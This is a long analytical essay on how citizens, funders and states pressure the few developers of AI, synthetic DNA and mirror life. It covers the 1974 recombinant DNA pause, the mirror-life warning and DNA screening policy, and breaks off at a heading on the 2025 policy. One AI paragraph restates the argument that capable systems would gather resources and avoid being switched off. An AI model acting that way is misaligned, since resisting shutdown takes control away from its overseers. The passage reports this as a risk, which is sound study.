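# How citizens, advocates, investors and states can influence the few developers whose technologies carry existential risk

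## The few developers, the levers and how to judge an effect

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Some of these risks are natural, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Others come from technologies that people build, and a few of those technologies have only a handful of developers. Citizens, campaigners, investors, governments and the developers' own employees have tried to change what these developers do through petitions, lawsuits, shareholder votes, resignations, statutes and persuasion. Their attempts range from a pause in genetic engineering that biologists called for in 1974 to the orders that the US government gave AI companies in 2026.

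Most writers also use a lower threshold than extinction. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) call a risk catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. The lower threshold is often more practical. Kemp (2023), writing mainly about climate change, argues that the usual definitions of "existential" are of little use for assessing catastrophic risk.

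### Why these technologies are on the list

The worry about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two routes to disaster. Society may hand over one decision after another until it can no longer remove the machines, or the machines may multiply or improve too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Machines that are merely indifferent to human survival could cause either disaster, because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Many researchers have rejected this worry, some because they thought AGI was remote and others because they expected it to be no more dangerous than earlier technologies. But the heads of two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined hundreds of scientists in 2023 in warning that AI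 might cause human extinction, as Kemp (2025) notes in *Goliath's Curse*.

The fear with engineered organisms is that somebody will design or rebuild a virus or other pathogen that causes a pandemic. The genome of the virus behind COVID-19 has only about 30,000 chemical letters, and a laboratory can assemble one that size from pieces of DNA bought by post. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building poliovirus from scratch in 2002. The materials would now cost under $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a US think tank. The work still takes skill, and nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a weapon, but IFP is concerned that AI will soon supply much of that skill.

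Molecular nanotechnology, meaning programmable machines that would build objects atom by atom, is the most speculative of the three. Nobody has built such a machine, so the case for concern rests on theory. The machines might copy themselves uncontrollably or produce weapons cheaply and in bulk.

### How few developers there are

A frontier developer is one of the few organisations able to build the most capable, and potentially most dangerous, systems of their kind. In AI, this requires large amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. The margins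 of error are wide, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The list leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from companies like these, which depend on a few chip makers.

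DNA synthesis is less concentrated. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, the kind most useful for assembling a virus; 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader map of more than 700 known providers of synthetic DNA and RNA. The market may once have been more concentrated. Five firms that founded an industry consortium in 2009 estimated their joint share of world capacity at about 80%, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Because that figure measures capacity rather than the number of firms, comparing it with IFP's count does not prove that the market has spread out. But getting 80% of gene-length makers to adopt a rule would now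 mean reaching about 160 companies. Benchtop machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which the US non-profit NTI expects to disrupt the centralised market, would increase that number.

DNA makers also differ from AI companies in that they sell an ingredient, which becomes dangerous when a customer misuses it to make a pathogen. Pressure on them is therefore aimed at making them more selective about whom they sell to.

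Molecular nanotechnology has no developer comparable to OpenAI that campaigners could write to. Many firms sell nanomaterials, such as coatings and very fine particles, but none is known to be close to making a programmable factory that builds things atom by atom.

### Kemp's argument, and the reply from competition

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, generalised from this kind of concentration in a 2021 BBC article. He argued that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies share one source, "secretive, unchecked, power" (quoted on the site of CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk). *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) explains the reasoning. The known routes to a global catastrophe take money, equipment and years of undisturbed work, and only large institutions have all three. Two states hold almost 90% of nuclear warheads, and about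 100 producers account for the vast majority of carbon dioxide emissions. The institutions keep the profits while everybody carries the risk, and weak oversight lets them keep quiet about what they know, as fossil fuel companies did about global warming for decades.

FJehn finds support for Kemp in a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, in which a would-be bioterrorist must complete a chain of difficult steps. In the model, a few well-equipped actors are more dangerous than many weak ones. This gives Kemp only limited support, because the model is about people who want to do harm. FJehn grants that the institutions in question probably don't. They accept the danger because they seek profit and have competitors.

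That concession leads to the main reply, which is that if rivalry makes a company take the risk, restraining the company leaves the rivalry in place and another developer takes over. Kemp accepts much of this. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp welcomes the 1980s diplomacy that aimed to cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80%, but notes that it did not prevent new arms races and concludes that the drivers of such races need attention too.

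How much the reply matters depends on how quickly a rival could fill the gap. In AI, it seems a rival could do so very quickly. Google DeepMind was using almost as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, was using more than OpenAI had twelve months earlier (615,000 H100-equivalents against 386,000). And because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, if either stopped training new models, the chips' owners could rent them to a competitor. There is also spare capacity beyond the five developers, whose combined share of the world's AI computing power Epoch AI puts at probably under half. A rival would also need experienced staff, who are harder to replace than chips. Still, the exit of one leading company would probably delay the field by months rather than years.

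Kemp could still be right about which companies to pressure. Competition is a strong objection to pressuring a single developer but a much weaker one to pressuring all five, because a rule that bound all five would leave far fewer capable rivals to take over the work.

### Fifteen levers, and two ways to move a developer

A lever is a way for an outsider or an employee to change what a developer does. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides levers into two types. Extrinsic measures are for developers who do not want to choose the safer design. They are either constraints, which require or forbid something, or incentives, which make one choice more rewarding than another. Intrinsic measures are meant to make developers want the safer design, through professional norms, messengers they respect, better framing of the message, or a stigma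 on reckless work.

The division is less clean in practice, Baum points out, because every extrinsic measure provokes a reaction among the people it targets, and that reaction can decide whether the measure works. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their pets succeed with almost no enforcement, because owners come to agree with them. A ban on burning the US flag might lead people to burn more flags in protest. Both examples come from far outside AI, so they show that such reactions are possible but not how AI researchers would react.

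*15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) has the fullest list of levers, sorted into direct work, governance, better decisions and economics. The table re-sorts all fifteen by Baum's division.

| Kind of measure | Wehner's levers | How they act on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic, constraint | Regulate; sue; set standards | Forbid or require conduct, or create a duty that a court can enforce |
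| Extrinsic, incentive | Invest; sell to them; buy from them; shape their market; insure them; build something for them | Make the safer choice cheaper or the riskier one dearer |
| Intrinsic | Join them; collaborate; convince; spread memes; set social expectations; change the talent pipeline | Change what the people inside believe and value, or who those people are |

Several entries could go in other categories. A standard is only advice until a law or purchasing contract requires it. Public shaming starts as a penalty but becomes an intrinsic measure if staff come to share the disapproval. An employee can persuade colleagues but can also threaten to leave, which gives the developer an incentive to change.

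Many of the levers can raise risk as well as lower it. Wehner's example of investor power is SoftBank, which made its funding of OpenAI conditional on a change in the company's governance and so pushed it towards a for-profit structure, an outcome safety campaigners would hardly want. Investing in a developer or going to work for one may also speed up the technology that worries the investor or recruit. Insurance is limited in a different way, because an insurer can price ordinary accidents but nobody would be left to claim after an existential catastrophe.

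Wehner lists levers that could put pressure on developers but does not measure what any of them achieves. Wehner says the list came from a day's thought and is confident that each lever is real, but grants that they differ in strength. Finding out which levers have ever influenced a developer requires studying actual cases.

### When a developer yields, and what that is worth

A simple model helps in reading the cases. Call the cost of complying with a demand *C*, the probability that refusal brings a penalty *p*, and the size of the penalty *L*. A developer that cares only about its own interests yields when

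*C* < *p* × *L*.

A penalty here can be a fine, a lost contract, a wave of resignations or a ruined reputation. Its effect depends on the developer's own estimate of *p*, so a severe law has little effect if nobody expects the state to enforce it. The penalty must also depend on whether the developer complies, because a company gains nothing by giving way to campaigners who will attack it just as hard afterwards.

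Levers act on different parts of the inequality. A regulator raises *L*, an investigative journalist raises *p*, and an engineer who builds a cheap safety tool lowers *C*. Intrinsic measures add a term that the bare model lacks, the value the developer itself puts on safety, which offsets part of the cost. A clumsy threat can shrink that value, which is the backlash Baum describes. For DNA makers, nearly every term is small. Checking customers costs money, the benefit goes to the public, and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA back to its maker. IFP argues that firms in that position will not act unless they have to.

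A concession is a change of conduct, or a promise of one, that a developer makes under pressure. Substitution, in which rivals take up the work that the developer gives up, cancels part of the concession's effect. If a concession removes an amount of risk *r* at one developer, and rivals restore a fraction *s* of it, total risk falls by *r* × (1 − *s*).

The following numbers are invented. Four AI developers each add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe this decade, 4 points in all. Campaigners ask one of them to hold back its next model for six months of outside testing, which would cost the company $200 million. If it refuses, it has a 10% chance of losing $1.5 billion in fines and customers. That is an expected penalty of $150 million, less than the cost of the delay, so the company refuses. Then a leaked document raises the chance to 20%, the expected penalty doubles to $300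 million, and the company agrees to the testing.

The delay and the testing take 0.4 points off the developer's share of the risk. But customers do not wait, and rivals rush out models, which adds back three quarters of the reduction, or 0.3 points. Total risk falls from 4 points to 3.9. If the rivals were also more careless, so that the same work carried one and a half times the risk when they did it, they would add 0.45 points instead. Total risk would then rise to 4.05 points, slightly higher than before, even though the campaign had won its demand.

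If a law imposes the same testing on all four developers, together they remove 1.6 points of risk. Only newcomers beyond the law's reach can step in, and they restore a tenth of that, so total risk falls by 1.44 points, to 2.56. Each developer makes the same concession as before, but its share of the net reduction is now 0.36 points instead of 0.1.

The effect of substitution need not be proportional to the share of firms that act. IFP modelled an attacker who shops around among DNA makers, and found that raising the share of firms that screen their orders from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, while protection improves rapidly once the share passes 50–60%. The model relies on assumed behaviour and IFP favours mandatory screening, but the logic is hard to fault, because one refusal matters little to a buyer who can easily find another seller. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argue that making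 only some AI systems safe does not remove the danger.

The type of concession also matters. A company that abandons a line of work leaves a gap for others to fill, while one that adds a safeguard to a product it keeps selling leaves a much smaller gap, as long as the safeguard does not drive customers away.

### Four tests

Four questions follow from the model, and they apply to every case of pressure on a developer, whatever the technology.

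One way to judge an effect is to ask whether the developer's conduct changed. The best evidence is something an outsider can check, such as a product withdrawn, a test carried out or an order refused. An announcement or promise counts only once somebody can show that the developer acted on it.

Companies drop projects for many reasons, and campaigners like to take the credit, so timing alone is weak evidence that a lever caused a change. The evidence is stronger if the developer explained its reasons at the time, if documents show what its managers feared, or if similar developers that did not face the pressure carried on as before.

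One test of an effect is whether it lasted. A developer can make a concession while newspapers are covering the issue and reverse it a year later, when *p* has fallen. Some concessions are still too recent to pass this test, however solid they look.

One test of an effect is whether it bore on catastrophic risk, which depends on both substitution and relevance. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, and Wehner expects the suit to change how AI companies gather their data. That would be a real effect of litigation, but it would have almost no bearing on whether AI causes a catastrophe. The test covers catastrophic risk, not strictly existential risk, because hardly any single concession could be shown to change the odds of extinction.

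A small example from IFP shows why these questions need separate answers. A DNA maker in Germany started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted a supplier that screens, so that they could qualify for US federal research grants. The cause is unusually clear because the company itself gave this reason, and the lever was another country's purchasing rules. It is uncertain whether the change will outlast those rules. The change also does little to reduce catastrophic risk as long as buyers the firm turns away can order from a maker that does not screen.

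## Biologists' moratoria: recombinant DNA in 1974 and mirror life since 2024

Twice in fifty years, biologists have publicly asked one another not to do experiments that some of them had been planning. The 1974 appeal concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The 2024 appeal concerned mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Both relied mainly on what Baum calls intrinsic measures, because the people asking had little leverage beyond their standing with colleagues.

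### The pause of 1974

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their co-workers showed how to insert foreign genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Researchers usually put the plasmids into *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other microbes. If an altered strain escaped from a laboratory, it might spread antibiotic resistance or genes from a tumour virus. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off an experiment with a monkey tumour virus after colleagues objected.

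Biologists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and Berg called a small group together at MIT the following April. The meeting led to an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

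The signatories wanted caution, but not a pause, in work with ordinary animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and devise guidelines. They called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concerns were based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there was hardly any data.

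Many scientists protested the pause, but everybody observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody could have checked every laboratory, but no breach has come to light.

The pause ended seven months later, in February 1975, when about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, meaning bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The meeting was quarrelsome, but Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* recorded "virtually unanimous acceptance" that every experiment's plan must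 include adequate containment. A few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

NIH turned these principles into guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. Any laboratory that wanted NIH money for this work had to follow them. NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1978, as tests suggested that the weakened bacteria survived poorly and that tumour-virus DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed NIH's prior approval.

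### A city council steps in

On the day NIH released its guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, crowded into City Hall to argue about whether Harvard and MIT should do this research in their city. Harvard planned a special laboratory for it, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted a ban. Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, reported at the time in *Current Opinion* that the council voted 5–4 two weeks later for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, so the city's pause lasted almost as long as the one Berg's group had requested.

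The council also wanted a review board. The city manager, Sullivan (1976), received conflicting advice about whether to fill it with supporters and opponents of the research. Sullivan appointed a board with no specialists in recombinant DNA. Its members, who included a public health nurse, a physician and a former city councillor, had to decide whether P3 experiments could harm public health in Cambridge.

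In December 1976 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra local rules. The Cambridge City Council (1977) put these into an ordinance, which, for instance, required each institution to prepare a manual of its procedures. The council passed it unanimously. *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that even Vellucci voted for it after losing the fight for a ban. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance applied regardless of who funded the research. That mattered more once companies became interested. In 1980 the council revived the board to study manufacturing with recombinant DNA (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

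The Cambridge moratorium is better evidence of outside influence than the Berg letter, because elected councillors delayed work that scientists at both universities wanted to proceed with. It probably had little effect on risk, because it covered only one city and laboratories elsewhere could run the same experiments under the NIH guidelines.

### Why scientists complied, and who was left out

The 1974 pause was a small burden on the scientists it covered. It delayed two types of experiment for a few months, and because rivals were waiting too, nobody who complied expected to fall behind. Only a handful of groups could do the work. Cohen, who supplied other laboratories with an important early plasmid, made recipients promise not to use it for those experiments. Scientists who went ahead anyway risked their reputation and quite possibly an NIH grant. In Britain, the Medical Research Council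 told its own laboratories to hold off as well. In the yielding model, *C* was small and *p* × *L* was large. AI companies raise their own money and have no equivalent of NIH.

The letter clearly changed what scientists did, and their reasons are on record. But it probably prevented no disaster, because the experiments turned out to be far safer than the signatories had feared. Nobody could have known that in 1974, and it was sensible to wait seven months to allow time to find out. The letter's more lasting result was a system of oversight through NIH guidelines and local biosafety committees, which still govern this kind of research in the United States.

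Critics objected to who had made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, a 25-year retrospective, describes those present as "an elite group". The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, which confined the discussion to laboratory safety, the subject on which scientists could claim the most authority.

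Berg and other defenders replied that the meeting lasted less than four days and could not have agreed on anything broader. They noted that journalists had attended, and argued that raising the alarm early had earned the public's trust. The claim about trust looks doubtful, given the crowds in Cambridge sixteen months later. But the citizens' board reached nearly the same conclusion on safety as the scientists. One board in a university city can't settle the matter, though its decision counts against the fear that lay people would have banned the research. It has no bearing on the complaint about weapons and human genetics, which were outside the board's remit too.

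### The gene-edited babies of 2018

The best-known failure of a professional norm in biology came later, in human genetics. In December 2015 the organising committee of a summit held by American, British and Chinese scientific academies declared it irresponsible to make babies from gene-edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

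Although three edited children pose no existential risk, the case is relevant because almost everything that had made the 1974 pause easy to keep was missing. Thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, the editing tool involved, and no single funder could stop them all. The norm had no end date, so complying meant giving up the work indefinitely, while whoever went first could hope to become famous. He Jiankui also worked largely in secret. Several foreign scientists knew of his plan and some advised against it, but none publicly warned about it.

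The norm was also less clear than it looked. In 2017 a report from the US academies accepted that clinical trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, and He Jiankui treated the report as support for his work.

The Chinese state then punished He Jiankui, which his profession could not do. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and in 2021 China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, had called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making gene-edited babies, with governments pledging to enforce it at home. Governments made no such agreement, although the World Health Organization (WHO) published governance recommendations in 2021. By 2025 several US start-ups were openly working towards editing embryos.

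### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, a property chemists call chirality. Life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Natural bacteria could not evolve into mirror bacteria because they would have to reverse all these molecules at once, so mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody builds them.

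In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems detect microbes largely through molecules that fit together, and mirror-image molecules would often fail to fit. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the breakdown that normally precedes an immune response, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply unchecked in a very wide range of animals and plants.

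Outside the body, the viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve either, since *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. Designers could make the bacteria depend on a chemical found only in the laboratory, but someone else could later engineer bacteria without that safeguard. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of species, including humans.

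The 38 authors came from nine countries and included two Nobel laureates. Most say they were sceptical at first. Some had been trying to build mirror life themselves, which gives their warning some extra credence. They included recipients of a 2019 US National Science Foundation grant, which Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts at $3 million and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) at $4 million. Kate Adamala, one of those who changed their minds, explained in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the same properties that had made mirror cells attractive, such as resistance to viruses and to immune attack, now seemed frightening.

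The inquiry into mirror life began partly outside the profession. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces it to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose biosecurity staff had suggested looking into the subject. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity questions, including that one. Scientists had raised the danger as early as 1992, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly. A funder's specific worry seems to have started the work, and the analysis then persuaded people with the expertise to build mirror life.

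Adamala and colleagues recommended that funders not support attempts to make mirror organisms and that governments consider laws against creating them. They also wanted to block two steps toward such organisms, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins. They suggested monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components, much as some DNA makers already check ordinary orders. But they proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine. Such molecules cannot reproduce, and as drugs they can last longer in the body than ordinary ones.

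### What followed the warning

Two of the warning's authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They have a stake in that claim and would not know about a secret project. The claim is still plausible, because the field was tiny and several of its leading figures had signed the warning. Adamala's reason for stopping is clear because she has explained it in public. The reason is less clear for the American, European and Chinese projects that Ireland describes as scaled back or abandoned, since some of them may have been ending anyway.

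Supporters of the warning then tried to make it a wider norm. In February 2025 a conference at Asilomar marked the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Meetings followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September, and the US National Academies held a workshop on 29 September. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit connected with people who wrote the warning, supported much of this activity.

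There was less agreement on how much related research to restrict. Ireland reports that biosecurity specialists tend to want tighter limits on mirror chemistry, while people in medicine and biotechnology fear that limits would stifle useful work. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), more than 125 people at a workshop in Washington in October 2025 discussed how oversight and public debate could keep pace with the science, but set aside the question of whether anyone should ever build mirror life.

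Funders have taken the most concrete steps. Ireland reports that several in the US have said either that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life or that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse.

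International bodies have mostly issued advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. According to United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers judged the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. WHO published a *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February, and in October the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* brought the subject to the European Commission's attention. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is still preparing its recommendations. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen.

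Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium in February 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that this was disappointing, because agreeing not to do research that directly leads to mirror life seemed "a simple ask". In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) was still explaining the basic science to policymakers who might be new to the subject.

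### The case against acting early

Some biologists doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Scientific American that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Others point to glycans, complex sugars that help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from invaders. Natural glycans are less uniform in handedness than proteins or DNA, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do. Scientists could test some of these claims without building a mirror organism, and Fady's centre has listed suitable experiments. Its early simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

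Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou whose group makes mirror molecules, has published the fullest dissent (Zhu, 2025). Zhu agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms, mirror or natural, but thinks restrictions now would be premature. The group spent nearly four years making a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and is still years from success. Nobody can yet build even a natural self-replicating cell from its parts.

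Zhu therefore proposes deciding on rules only once somebody builds such a cell. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time.

The central disagreement is about how much time there is. Adamala and colleagues expect that once scientists can build a bacterium from wholly synthetic parts, they could build a mirror one the same way if they had the mirror parts. Zhu's checkpoint is therefore safest if those parts remain hard to make. Zhu wants a mirror ribosome because it could greatly speed up drug discovery, but it is also the tool most likely to make mirror parts easier to produce. Zhu replies that the simplified version could make only short peptides and small proteins. Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody then put it into a living or synthetic cell.

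Zhu disagrees with the warning less than the argument over moratoria suggests. Both would allow work on mirror molecules and forbid a dangerous mirror organism, and the difficult cases lie in between. Zhu has a professional interest in keeping those cases open, but that doesn't make the technical objections wrong.

### Whether the restraint can last

Researchers who gave up on creating mirror life have so far sacrificed very little. Most estimates put a working mirror bacterium 10 to 30 years away, and *Mirror life*, a UK government advice note, reports some consensus that it is at least decades away. These researchers can still work on mirror drugs or ordinary synthetic cells. No one else is known to have taken up the abandoned work.

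Both advantages will shrink as the technology improves. Restraint over mirror life has to hold indefinitely, whereas the 1974 pause had to last only seven months, with a meeting already promised at the end. Meanwhile, companies have commercial reasons to make larger mirror molecules more cheaply. As these parts become easier to buy, more people will be able to attempt the remaining steps towards mirror life, and conditions will come to resemble those in which He Jiankui worked. Refusals by a few US funders would not stop a wealthy individual or a state programme.

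If the warning is right about the danger, preventing a single mirror bacterium could matter more than everything the 1974 pause achieved. But one determined group could undo the restraint of all the others. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises this problem with proposals for researchers to stop and deliberate at agreed points. Such agreements can guide legitimate scientists, but they offer no protection against somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe.

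## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Somebody who wants to cause a pandemic will ignore a moratorium but may still have to buy DNA, and the seller can refuse. In synthesis screening, DNA makers check what a customer orders and who the customer is. A few companies began screening voluntarily about 25 years ago, and the US government is now requiring it of companies that sell to anyone doing federally funded biology.

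### What DNA makers sell and how they check orders

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Suppliers sell anything from short strands for routine laboratory tests to whole genes. Laboratories can also buy a benchtop machine and make the DNA themselves.

Screening software compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US definition, given in a federal form on OMB.report, a sequence was "of concern" if its best match was a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism had the same sequence. Without that exception, the software would raise many false alarms, because dangerous microbes share much of their DNA with harmless relatives.

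A supplier can still fill an order that produces a match, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. It first has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA, and it refuses the order if not. These follow-up checks are expensive because they take staff time.

### How companies came to screen

Blue Heron Biotech, an American firm founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen DNA orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try software that compared orders with the genomes of federally regulated pathogens. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life, to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. The wording arguably also covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, so DNA makers feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices.

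In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) think companies probably saw the article as a warning of the scandal that would follow any real misuse. That summer, Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

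By 2009 DNA synthesis companies were arguing about how much screening was enough. An association of German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would examine the closest match to each order. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a cheaper method in which software would check orders, without expert review, against a list of dangerous sequences that the two companies would keep up to date. Critics said this was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months.

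In November 2009 both companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five firms put their joint share of the market at 80%. They promised to check every customer and, as Bionity reported, to compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) says that one purpose of a shared protocol was to stop buyers from going from one company to the next until one agreed to sell.

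The companies acted before any law required it, as the biologists had in 1974. But they also wanted to prevent bad publicity and clumsy legislation, so the norm was never wholly voluntary. The 2009 dispute suggests that the norm was also fragile, since two market leaders were ready to lower the standard to save money.

### From guidance to a rule for buyers

In December 2006, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the government tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screen orders. Officials preferred voluntary guidelines, which were easy to update and needed no regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the guidelines in 2010 and revised them in October 2023.

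Later that month President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told agencies to make compliance a condition of funding for life-science research, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). From 26 April 2025, more than eighteen years after the advisory board proposed the idea, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed the framework.

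The framework did not require any company to screen, but a company that refused would lose its federally funded customers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding.

### Why a rule for buyers changes what sellers do

Screening DNA orders costs a company money that its rivals can save by not screening. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* adds that this disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper, because screening then makes up a larger share of the company's costs.

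The following figures are invented. Two companies each sell 50,000 genes a year at $100 apiece. Each gene costs $90 to make and another $4 to screen. The company that screens earns $6 a gene, or $300,000 a year. Its rival, which doesn't screen, earns $10 a gene, or $500,000 a year, and can use the extra $200,000 to cut prices and win customers. If the cost of making a gene later falls to $30, screening will account for about 12% of the screening company's costs instead of 4%.

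Now suppose the government funds the buyers of three quarters of these genes and forbids them to buy from suppliers that don't screen. The rival can then compete for only 25,000 orders. It would earn $250,000 if it won them all, but $300,000 if it started screening and kept its old customers. So it screens, and the first company no longer faces a cheaper competitor for funded customers.

The result depends on the share of buyers the government funds. If that share were below 70%, the rival might do better to give up the funded buyers and take all the private ones.

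The incentive to screen also depends on whether anyone checks. A company that falsely declares that it screens earns $500,000 if it isn't caught and at most $250,000 if it is. Leaving fines aside, screening is more profitable than lying only if the chance of exposure is above 80%. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies' declarations, as the 2024 framework mainly did.

### The executive order of May 2025 and the new policy

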